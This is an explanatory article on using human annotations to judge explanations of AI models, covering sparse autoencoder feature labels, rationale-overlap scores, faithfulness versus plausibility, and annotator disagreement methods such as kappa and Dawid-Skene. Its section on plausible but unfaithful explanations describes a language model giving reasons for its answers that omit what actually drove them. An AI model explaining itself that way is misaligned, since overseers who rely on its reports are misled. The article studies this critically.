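# Human labels as the standard of correctness when explaining AI models

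## What human labels are used for, and what an explanation can be true of

A human label, or annotation, is a judgement that a person records about an item, such as that a photograph shows a dog, that a comment is abusive, or that one answer is better than another. The person who records it is called an annotator, and may be a crowd worker paid per item or a specialist such as a radiologist. People who build AI models train them on labelled examples, then judge whether a model's answers are correct by comparing them with labels, which serve as the reference standard. They also use labels to check explanations, which are statements about what a model does or why.

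Using labels to judge explanations is harder to defend than using them to judge answers. A radiologist who has looked at a scan is in a good position to judge whether a model read it correctly. She has not looked inside the model, so it is unclear why her opinion should settle how the model read it. Even so, when Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, the most common way of evaluating an explanation was comparing it with expert knowledge, used by 44.1%. The same share reported that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

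### Three jobs for a label

Some labels name things inside a model. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers and then turns those back into words, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the numbers in the middle activations. A feature is a unit or direction in the activations to which someone has given a description, such as "plural nouns". The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations out of a few ingredients from a large learned set. In the version that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe, the SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list

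$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises the use of many entries, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries in $f$ are above zero for any one input. Each entry is a feature.

This training does not attach words to the features. Someone has to read the texts on which a feature is active and work out what they have in common. If the texts contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the feature gets the label "mathematics". In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 features that experts had described by hand in two language models. Of these, 101 features, spread across 18 layers, had the same label, "plural nouns". The experts had qualified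 some of the labels in their notes, with remarks like "scientific contexts" or "not sure if spurious". All 101 labels may be true, but a reader who has only the label cannot tell which of those features it describes.

An SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to describe. So researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another, called an LLM judge, grade them.

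Preference labels are used differently. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. The chatbot produces two answers, and an annotator picks the second. Developers use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. The label records which answer the annotator preferred, but not whether that answer would remove the stain.

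Then there are labels that serve as an answer key. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which concerns the UK Employment Tribunal, annotators read the full text of a judgment and recorded the legal category and the outcome of each claim in it. Their guidelines told them to create the definitive "ground truth" for grading machine-learning models and human experts alike. It may seem odd to let one group of people write the truth by which another group gets its marks. But the annotators had the judgment in front of them, and a tribunal's decision is normally there in writing. (The guidelines also had them mark whether the text made the outcome discernible at all.)

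### A feature called "insults"

For example, a model might flag abusive comments on a news site. Researchers train an SAE on its activations, read the comments that most activate one feature, find "idiot", "moron" and harsher words, and label the feature "insults".

This model is invented, but similar ones exist. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity and gives a separate score for insults. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. The invented model's feature also resembles real ones. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), researchers fed a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through SAEs for two language models. They kept the five most strongly active features and the ten active on the most tokens (words or pieces of words), then read the features'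 descriptions and discarded the irrelevant ones. Each method left between three and eight features per layer.

The label "insults" can be a claim about the world, that someone has written something to demean someone else when the feature is active. It can be a claim about people, that readers judge the comments that activate the feature to be insulting. Or it can be a claim about the model, about what activates the feature and what the rest of the model does with it. These claims are easy to confuse because all three are true for a comment like "You're an idiot".

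They differ on less typical comments. Suppose the feature actually responds to a family of words that were common in abusive training comments, regardless of who wrote them or what the writer meant.

| Comment | Did the writer mean to demean someone? | Do most strangers call it an insult? | Is the feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Happy birthday, you old bastard." (to a close friend) | no | yes | yes |
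| "I'm sure you did your best, as always." (to a rival) | yes | no | no |
| "I am a gay man." | no | no | yes |

If the test set contains only comments like the first three, the explanation "insults" matches the strangers' labels perfectly, even though it is wrong about two of the three writers. It is also wrong about the model in every case, because the model is responding to vocabulary. "Words common in abusive comments" would explain the feature correctly, although it would be a bad account of what an insult is.

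The last row is a real example. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely for naming an identity.

Perspective also shows how a claim about the world can differ from a claim about people's judgements. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the scores as measuring "perceived impact", and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Whether people leave is a fact about their behaviour that annotators can only guess at, and there is some reason to think they often guess wrong. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

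Labels also depend on who is asked and what they are asked. The documentation of garak, a tool for testing language models, describes Perspective's insult category as an "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment" towards a person or group. "The minister handled this badly" could fit that description, though few readers would call it an insult. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement on 85% of comments. Even when participants all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

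For the claim about the model, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. The "insults" feature fails the first condition on the remark to the rival. Reading comments cannot settle whether it meets the second. Ronge and colleagues point out that researchers usually describe features based only on the texts that activate them, so the descriptions carry no information about how the features affect the output.

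The last row of the table can be read in two ways. The feature might stand for insults, in which case its activation on "I am a gay man" was a mistake, or it might stand for "insults or mentions of gay people", in which case the activation was correct. The activations are the same either way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the standard example, in which poor lighting makes a horse set off the state that dogs normally set off. The problem is to explain why that state is an incorrect "dog" rather than a correct "dog, or horse in poor light".

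On some accounts, what a state represents depends on its function. Developers trained the comment model to reproduce annotators' flags, so the function of the feature is arguably to track what *annotators call* abusive. If so, the annotators' labels bear more directly on the claim about the model than it first seemed, though they still do not show which cues the model learned to use to match them.

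Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use it for single neurons, directions in activation space, the units of an SAE and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two further senses, the signal inside the model and the thing the signal is about. An SAE provides the signals, and someone then adds the hypothesis that one of them is about, for example, insults.

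### Labels as evidence and labels as part of the answer

When a radiologist marks a tumour on a scan, her label is evidence that the tumour is there, and a biopsy can show that it is wrong even if ten colleagues agree with her. No comparable test exists when readers report that a joke offended them, because their reaction is part of what makes "this joke is offensive to these readers" true.

A single dataset can contain both kinds of label. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed ratings of 10,000 short texts, each rated by about 20 people. For one question, annotators had to judge whether the text was *intended* to be humorous, regardless of whether they found it funny. The correct answer doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions. Two thousand of the texts came from a collection of jokes, so marking one of those "not humorous" was a mistake. Men and women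 made this mistake at almost the same rate (3.79% and 3.70% of their ratings).

Annotators also rated whether they felt hurt by the text, either personally or on someone else's behalf. Women gave higher ratings than men, and no collection of jokes could show that either group was wrong.

For a third question, raters judged, among other things, whether the text would be offensive to a large number of people. Their answers are forecasts about other people, which can be wrong, though they are easy to mistake for reports of the raters' own reactions. For a pun that uses "blind" as a verb, women's average rating was 2.2 and men's was 0.17, which can hardly both be good forecasts about the same public.

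Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction into symbols. In the evidence case each item $j$ has one true answer $\mu_j$, and every annotator's label is a more or less noisy reading of it. "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" is such an item. In the other case annotator $i$ has a truth of her own,

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is now the shared interpretation and $\delta_{ij}$ is her stable departure from it. Whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive might work like this. Noise remains in both cases. A tired annotator can click "offensive" on a remark that does not offend her, and on a second look she would take it back. So making the annotator's view part of the answer does not make her infallible. It does mean that the correction has to come from her.

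Labels on the same subject can play different roles, depending on what annotators are asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) compares three groups of 20 annotators who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time. A control group answered the same question as the second group with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. When annotators apply detailed guidelines, a label is evidence about whether a post breaks a written rule, and an annotator can be wrong about that. High agreement shows that annotators applied the rule consistently, but it is not evidence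 that the rule captures hatefulness.

If a claim about the "insults" feature is about what certain readers find insulting, those readers' labels are part of what makes it true or false, but if it is about what writers intended, the labels are only evidence. The labels are also indirect evidence about the model, since they describe the comments it received and not what it did with them.

### Nothing to compare the explanation with

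The claim about the model is harder to settle than one might expect, even though the model is available to inspect. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, specify completely and exactly what it computes, but nobody can read them. An explanation such as "this feature detects insults" is easy to understand but too vague to predict what the model will do with the next comment.

Suppose one method describes the feature as "insults" and another as "swear words". Both descriptions are readable and sensible. Comparing each with a correct, readable account of the feature would settle the choice, but anyone who had that account would not need the methods. Sanity checks can rule out plainly broken methods, but they don't show which of two passing methods is correct. Picking the description that sounds more reasonable relies on human judgement about something humans cannot observe.

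Better tools have not removed this problem. Kim and colleagues list the lack of a correct explanation to check against as the first obstacle to diagnosing SAE features. Anthropic had the same problem in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Some errors in the text are easy to catch, as when one explanation claimed that the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" and it did not. A false claim about the model's internal reasoning is harder to catch, because there is no transcript of that reasoning to check.

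One reply is that the standard is missing partly because people don't understand the world well enough, which looking inside networks can't fix. To check whether some numbers represent insults, researchers have to know both what the numbers do and what an insult is, precisely enough to decide cases that nobody has considered yet. They can verify that a small network performs modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) because they have an exact definition of modular addition, but nobody has one for insults, cars, or having a goal.

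This seems correct about labels like "insults" but less so about simpler ones like "active on these forty words." The simpler label needs no theory of insults, and a moderator could still use it to predict that polite cruelty will get through and that friends swearing at each other will be blocked.

Without a direct comparison, researchers use several rival standards. The oldest is agreement with annotators, which counts an explanation as correct if it matches what people marked or wrote for the same item. This measures plausibility (how convincing the explanation is to people) more directly than faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process inside the model). A second standard is prediction, which counts an explanation as correct to the extent that it lets someone predict the feature's activations or the model's outputs. A third is intervention, in which researchers change something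 in the model or its input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. A fourth is reconstruction, the standard behind natural language autoencoders, which counts an explanation as correct if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Researchers can also plant a behaviour or mechanism in a model and test an explanation method against that known answer.

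## Judging explanations by their match with human annotations

Suppose the comment model flags "You're an idiot" and an explanation method highlights the word "idiot". That looks right, because most people would have highlighted the same word. If the method had highlighted "an", they would suspect a mistake. The oldest standard scores explanations by this kind of agreement. Annotators mark a rationale in each input, meaning the part they think is the reason for the label. A program then measures how closely the method's rationale matches theirs.

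Collecting human rationales takes work, but anyone can then score a new method against them with little effort. The scores are also comparable across methods. Researchers had been testing their methods on different tasks with different measures, so DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human rationales, ranging from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. Users can also check the standard themselves. For example, a moderator who knows nothing about neural networks can still see whether the highlighted words are insulting.

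The best argument for the standard is that a mismatch can expose a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that recognises boats by the water around them would do well on any test set in which the boats are at sea. A heat map that highlights the water instead of the boat reveals the problem, and if annotators have outlined the boats, a program can check a million photographs for this pattern.

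### Scoring the overlap

Let $H$ be the set of words that the annotator highlighted and $M$ the set that the method highlighted. Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}.$$

The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the method's words that the annotator also chose, with recall $R$, the share of the annotator's words that the method found:

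$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For example, in the comment "You are a complete idiot and everyone here knows it", an annotator might highlight "You are a complete idiot", while an explanation method might highlight "complete", "idiot" and "everyone". Two words are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/5, and F1 is 0.5.

DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one fails. If the annotator had highlighted only "complete idiot", the IoU would have been 0.67 and the same explanation would have passed. Annotators do differ in this way. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three people label each of about 20,000 social media posts and highlight their reasons. Their agreement on the highlighted words was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Disagreeing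 Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that counting shared words ignores meaning, so a method gets no credit for highlighting a different word that makes the same point.

For methods that score every word instead of picking a set, DeYoung and colleagues lower the cut-off step by step and check whether the annotator's words score higher than the rest. The calculation is the same for images, with pixels in place of words. DFKI, a German AI research centre, also lists a cruder test called the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest-ranked pixels fall inside the annotated region.

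### Matching parts of a model to human concepts

The same measure can put names on parts of a model. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for the individual units of image classifiers:

1. Collect images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and so on, mostly pixel by pixel.
2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time, and mark the image regions where it does.
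3. Compute the IoU between those regions and the annotated regions for each of 1,197 concepts, over the whole collection.
4. Give the unit the name of the best-scoring concept, if the IoU is above 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is very low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best example units scored only 0.30, and that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. People still accepted many of the names. Among the units people could interpret in the last of five layers, raters found 71% of the automatic names descriptive, compared with 91% of human-written names. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had too few names for simple colours and textures. A unit that responds to something outside the collection can't score well, even if its meaning is clear.

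Bau and colleagues also mixed the 256 units of one layer together with a random rotation. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, which they took as evidence that individual units are meaningful. But a network that reverses the rotation at the next step gives exactly the same answers as the original, so the match with human concepts can fall sharply without any change in what the model does.

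In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to SAEs they trained on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. One set of annotations covers 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern. The other records which of 80 kinds of object appear in everyday scenes. For each attribute, they used F1 to measure how closely the photos on which a feature is active matched the photos that annotators marked.

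A single feature often covers only part of an attribute. Suppose annotators marked striped bellies in photos 1 to 4, feature A is active on photos 1 and 2, and feature B is active on 3, 4 and 9. Feature A alone has an F1 of 0.67. Together the two features cover all four photos with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.89. Klotz and colleagues therefore match several features to one attribute. Their procedure picks the feature that best fits the annotations, removes the photos it accounts for, and looks for the feature that best fits the remainder. It stops when F1 no longer improves or, by default, after three features. Because a larger SAE has more features that could match by chance, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

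A feature can match an attribute without responding to it. In one SAE, the four photos that most activated the feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues had an image-editing model change one thing at a time. This gave them 2,933 pairs of bird photos in which, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object disappears. If the matches are right, features matched to the new attribute should switch on, and features matched to the old one should switch off. The score is

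$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added.

As SAEs get larger, their match with human annotations can improve while their features track the annotated attribute less well. With CLIP and the bird photos, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features for one common type of SAE, but its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE types also responded less well to edits at large sizes. Across all the SAEs tested on those scenes, the multi-feature match had almost no correlation with the response to edits. The decline was milder with DINOv2, though, and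 one type of SAE responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes.

Some of the mismatches come from errors in the annotations. For "striped breast", one of the most activating photos showed a striped bird that was annotated as not striped. Even a perfect response to the edits would show only that stripes activate the feature, not that the image model uses it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes the same criticism of Network Dissection.

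### Convincing and wrong

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) objects that comparing explanations with human annotations measures their plausibility, when evaluations should measure their faithfulness. A program trained on human explanations can learn to write convincing ones whether or not they describe what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also want to exclude human-provided correct answers, which record what the model *should* have done, because an explanation of a wrong answer has to be as accurate as an explanation of a right one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation may be the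 worst case, since the judge will rely on it.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of an invented film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classes the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and replacing that word with "Hawaii" changes the answer to positive. But a person asked to justify a negative label would highlight "disappointed".

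| Explanation | True of the model? | IoU with the human rationale |
|---|---|---|
| "Iran" | yes | 0 |
| "disappointed" | no | 1 |

The false explanation gets full marks, while the true one, which users of the model need to know, gets zero. DFKI's catalogue repeats a recommendation to score only inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. That would exclude this review but wouldn't solve the problem. The model would also correctly classify "A dull film about Iran" as negative, perhaps for the same bad reason, and highlighting "dull" would still score higher.

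The same problem arises when language models explain their own answers, and their explanations are more persuasive. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe a model that was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It answered yes, explaining that throw-ins are common in football. When the two answer options were swapped, it answered no, explaining that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but neither mentions the order of the options.

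Beyond these single cases, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether more plausible explanations tend to be more faithful, and found a correlation below 0.04 in every model they compared. They used about 400 examples per model from a task of saying how two sentences are related. To measure plausibility, they took the 20% of words that an explanation method ranked highest and computed the IoU with human rationales. To measure faithfulness, they checked how often those words preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size.

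This doesn't rule out a weak relationship, since samples of that size would often miss a correlation below about 0.14. The faithfulness measure is also unreliable. For one model, the highlighted words beat random ones 86.4% of the time when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, but only 42.6% when they replaced those words with words from other texts. Such noise would hide part of any real correlation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Still, these results don't support using overlap with human annotations as a substitute for faithfulness.

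### Are human rationales enough for a model?

If human rationales are the standard, they ought to contain what a model needs to reach the human label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets: personal attacks on Wikipedia, short and long film reviews, reading comprehension, fact-checking, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. They measured sufficiency as

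$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_H)\big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction from the full text $x$, and $x_H$ is the text with only the highlighted words left in. A score of 1 means that the highlighted words alone leave the model at least as confident as the full text did. They also measured comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words and keeps the rest.

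Human rationales often did badly on both measures. Comprehensiveness was higher with stronger models, but still only 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall. Sufficiency, by contrast, was lower for RoBERTa than for much simpler statistical models in five of the six datasets.

Sufficiency concerns the model's own prediction, so Carton and colleagues also checked how often RoBERTa reached the *human* label from the rationale alone. They judged the human rationales strong for fact-checking, reading comprehension and long film reviews, mixed for the sentence pairs, and poor for short film reviews and personal attacks. (In reading comprehension, accuracy rose when the model was given less text.) The personal attack data, where the words people highlighted were a poor basis for predicting the label, are the closest of the six datasets to the comment model.

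A low sufficiency score can result from a poor choice of highlights or from something the model has not learned. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the highlighted passage left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another example, an annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences about a man on a couch conflict. Those words would be enough for a person, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned the contrast. High scores can also mislead. The comment "makes sense. have a good one." contains no attack to highlight, and its empty rationale scored 0.971 because the model predicts "no attack" even when given no text.

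A later study, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), found that sufficiency reflects how much the *unhighlighted* words affect the prediction and does not indicate whether rationales will improve a classifier. So Carton and colleagues have shown that a model may need different words from the ones people pick, but not that human rationales are bad explanations of human labels. Their finding is still enough to support their conclusion that nobody should simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

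A rationale may not even explain the annotator's own decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the researchers had secretly changed.

### Testing the model's reasons

Defenders of the match can accept nearly all of this. They reply that matching human annotations tests a different claim, whether the model reasons in a way that people would find acceptable. In the film review, the score of zero wrongly penalizes the explanation "Iran", but it correctly indicates a fault in the model, which should not treat the name of a country as criticism. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, accordingly lists plausibility as a separate goal.

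Some evidence suggests that acceptable reasons matter in practice. Mathew and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human rationales showed less unintended bias against communities that are targets of hate speech. This kind of bias is behind the high toxicity score for "I am a gay man", and a test of accuracy alone could easily miss it.

The reply seems right, but it works only if the explanation is faithful. Researchers need other evidence of faithfulness before they can learn much about the model from the match with human annotations. Without it, a high score could mean that the model has good reasons or that the method highlights sensible words whatever the model does, and a low score could come from a flaw in either the model or the method.

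That evidence matters even more when developers train models to match human annotations. Muscato and colleagues compared ten ways of training a classifier on the human rationales in HateXplain. Accuracy ranged only from 0.66 to 0.70, while the overlap score ranged from 0.12 to 0.56. The classifier that lost the most confidence when its highlighted words were removed had the second-lowest overlap. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to attend to the words that experts had highlighted in biased news sentences. They recommend evaluating accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness separately. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model trained to imitate human rationales can base its decision on "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed".

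The reasons annotators accept are also not always the correct ones, and DFKI notes that models may find valid reasons that annotators did not mark. If a model detected a disease by a real sign that radiologists don't look for, even a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly, and the low score would wrongly count against both the explanation and the model.

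## Whether annotator disagreement is error or a difference of view

Comparing a model with human labels is simple when annotators agree, but often they don't. Suppose the comment model flags "Nice try, grandpa", which six of ten annotators call abusive and four call acceptable. It is unclear whether the model was right.

On the single-truth view, the comment has one correct label and some of the annotators got it wrong. Their labels differ in the way that ten imprecise thermometers give different readings in a room with only one temperature. On the label-variation view, both labels can be valid, because some people reasonably hear contempt where others hear teasing. The correct description of the comment is then the 60% to 40% split, and any single label loses information.

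### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually start by measuring how much annotators agree. The raw percentage can mislead when most comments are harmless, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree on most comments whatever they think of the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as she usually does. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

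For example, suppose two annotators label 100 comments. Both call 80 acceptable and both call 6 abusive. They split on the other 14, with each flagging 7 that the other lets through. Their raw agreement is 86%, which sounds good. But each of them flags 13 comments in total, so random labelling at those rates would already produce agreement of

$$p_e = 0.13^2 + 0.87^2 \approx 0.774,$$

and kappa is $(0.86 - 0.774)/(1 - 0.774) \approx 0.38$. The low figure makes sense, since at least one of them flagged 20 comments and they agreed on only 6 of those.

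If they had jointly flagged 43 comments, jointly passed 43 and disagreed on the same 14, raw agreement would still be 86%, but kappa would be 0.72. This makes it risky to compare kappas between datasets with different amounts of abuse.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the annotators are right. It rises when two people both wrongly flag "I am a gay man." A low kappa is consistent with either error or a difference of view, because careless annotators and thoughtful ones with different standards can produce the same number.

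### One true label and imperfect annotators

If each comment has one true label, the obvious way to find it is a majority vote. But a vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. They had patient records in mind, but the method works the same way for comments:

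1. Guess the label of every comment, for example by majority vote.
2. Using those guesses, work out how often each annotator flags abusive comments and how often she flags acceptable ones. Also work out how common abusive comments are.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is abusive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

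The formula for step 3, adapted from *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), is

$$P(y_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k),$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of comment $i$, $z_{im}$ is the label that annotator $m$ gave it, and $\pi_k$ is the share of comments whose true label is $k$. The term $\theta_m(z \mid k)$ is how often annotator $m$ gives the label $z$ to a comment whose true label is $k$.

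This can overrule the majority. Suppose 20% of comments are abusive, and the method has arrived at these rates for three annotators:

| Annotator | Share of abusive comments she or he flags | Share of acceptable comments she or he flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 2% |
| Ben | 40% | 5% |
| Carl | 40% | 5% |

Ana flags a comment that Ben and Carl let through. The majority label is "acceptable". The formula gives

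$$\text{abusive: } 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.0648,$$

$$\text{acceptable: } 0.8 \times 0.02 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0144,$$

so the probability that the comment is abusive is $0.0648/(0.0648 + 0.0144)$, or about 82%. Ben and Carl miss most abuse, so it means little that they let this comment through. Ana almost never flags an acceptable comment, so her flag means a lot.

The pattern of agreement between annotators can indicate who is reliable, even when no one's reliability is known beforehand. With the rates above, Ben's kappa would be 0.37 with Ana but only 0.19 with Carl. If both men agree more with Ana than with each other, a good explanation is that she reliably notices what each of them notices only some of the time.

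Dawid and Skene's method does well in simulations, where researchers know the true labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. The gap was wider (79.4% against 88.1%) in another simulated pool, where annotators' error rates depended on the true category. Majority voting can't account for such patterns, as when an annotator often misses abuse but rarely labels harmless text as abusive.

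Some items are harder than others, and the single-truth view can allow for that too. A later model called GLAD gives annotator $m$ a probability of labelling item $i$ correctly of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_m \beta_i)},$$

where $\alpha_m$ is her ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. When $\beta_i$ is close to zero, even an expert is right only about half the time. So a 6–4 split on "Nice try, grandpa" doesn't refute the single-truth view, because the comment may just be hard.

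These methods cannot detect an error that all the annotators share. Multiplying the terms in step 3 assumes that, once the true label is fixed, annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carl both miss a slur because it comes from an online game that neither of them plays. Their mistakes have the same cause, but the formula counts them as independent evidence. If Ana doesn't recognise the slur either, all three label the comment acceptable, and the formula gives a 99% probability that it is. More rounds of calculation won't correct this, because no annotator gave the comment a different label.

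Trusted labels from another source can help reveal errors that annotators share. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the labels of two language models, and started the calculation from 400 human labels. That could reveal errors that both models make but people don't. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, fixes the labels of a trusted subset in advance and uses them to correct the rest. But each trusted label came from five annotations, so this would not correct a mistake that people in general make.

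### More than one valid label

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that many differences between annotators' labels are not mistakes. She defines human label variation as plausible variation in annotation, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion or several correct options. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views can't all be right. She does count a difference as an error when it comes from something like inattention.

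Plank accepts a single truth for questions like "Does this image contain a bird?", on which people nearly always agree, but not for "Is this comment toxic?" or for some questions that have little to do with values. In one of her examples, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." One annotator could reasonably take this as a no, since something is clearly wrong, and another as a yes, since it doesn't sound serious.

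*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, traces disagreement to the data, the task design and the annotators themselves. Members of a community, for example, label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Under a majority vote, the larger group's labels would win, even if the smaller group understood the language better. But Xu and Jurgens warn against treating annotators as spokespeople for their demographic group. On less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment, demographics do not consistently explain how people label.

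If several labels are valid, a model should predict how people's judgements are distributed. Some models have a separate output for each annotator, and others directly predict the share of annotators who would choose each label. Disagreement can also be treated as partly error and partly difference of view. A method called NUTMEG estimates how competent the annotators are, to account for errors within a demographic group, and infers a separate label for each group, since the correct label may differ between groups.

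Scoring a predicted distribution requires a different measure from accuracy. One option is total variation,

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability that the model gave it. Another is cross-entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to a label that many people chose. Lower is better for both. Here is how three models would score on "Nice try, grandpa", with its 60/40 split:

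| Model's probability of "abusive" | Matches the majority? | Total variation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67, because the annotators are split. Only the third model fails on accuracy, but on the other measures it does much better than the first, which gives almost no weight to the four people who found the comment acceptable. If the comment is abusive, though, the first model deserves the best score. Choosing a measure therefore means assuming either that the minority labels are errors or that they reflect a difference of view.

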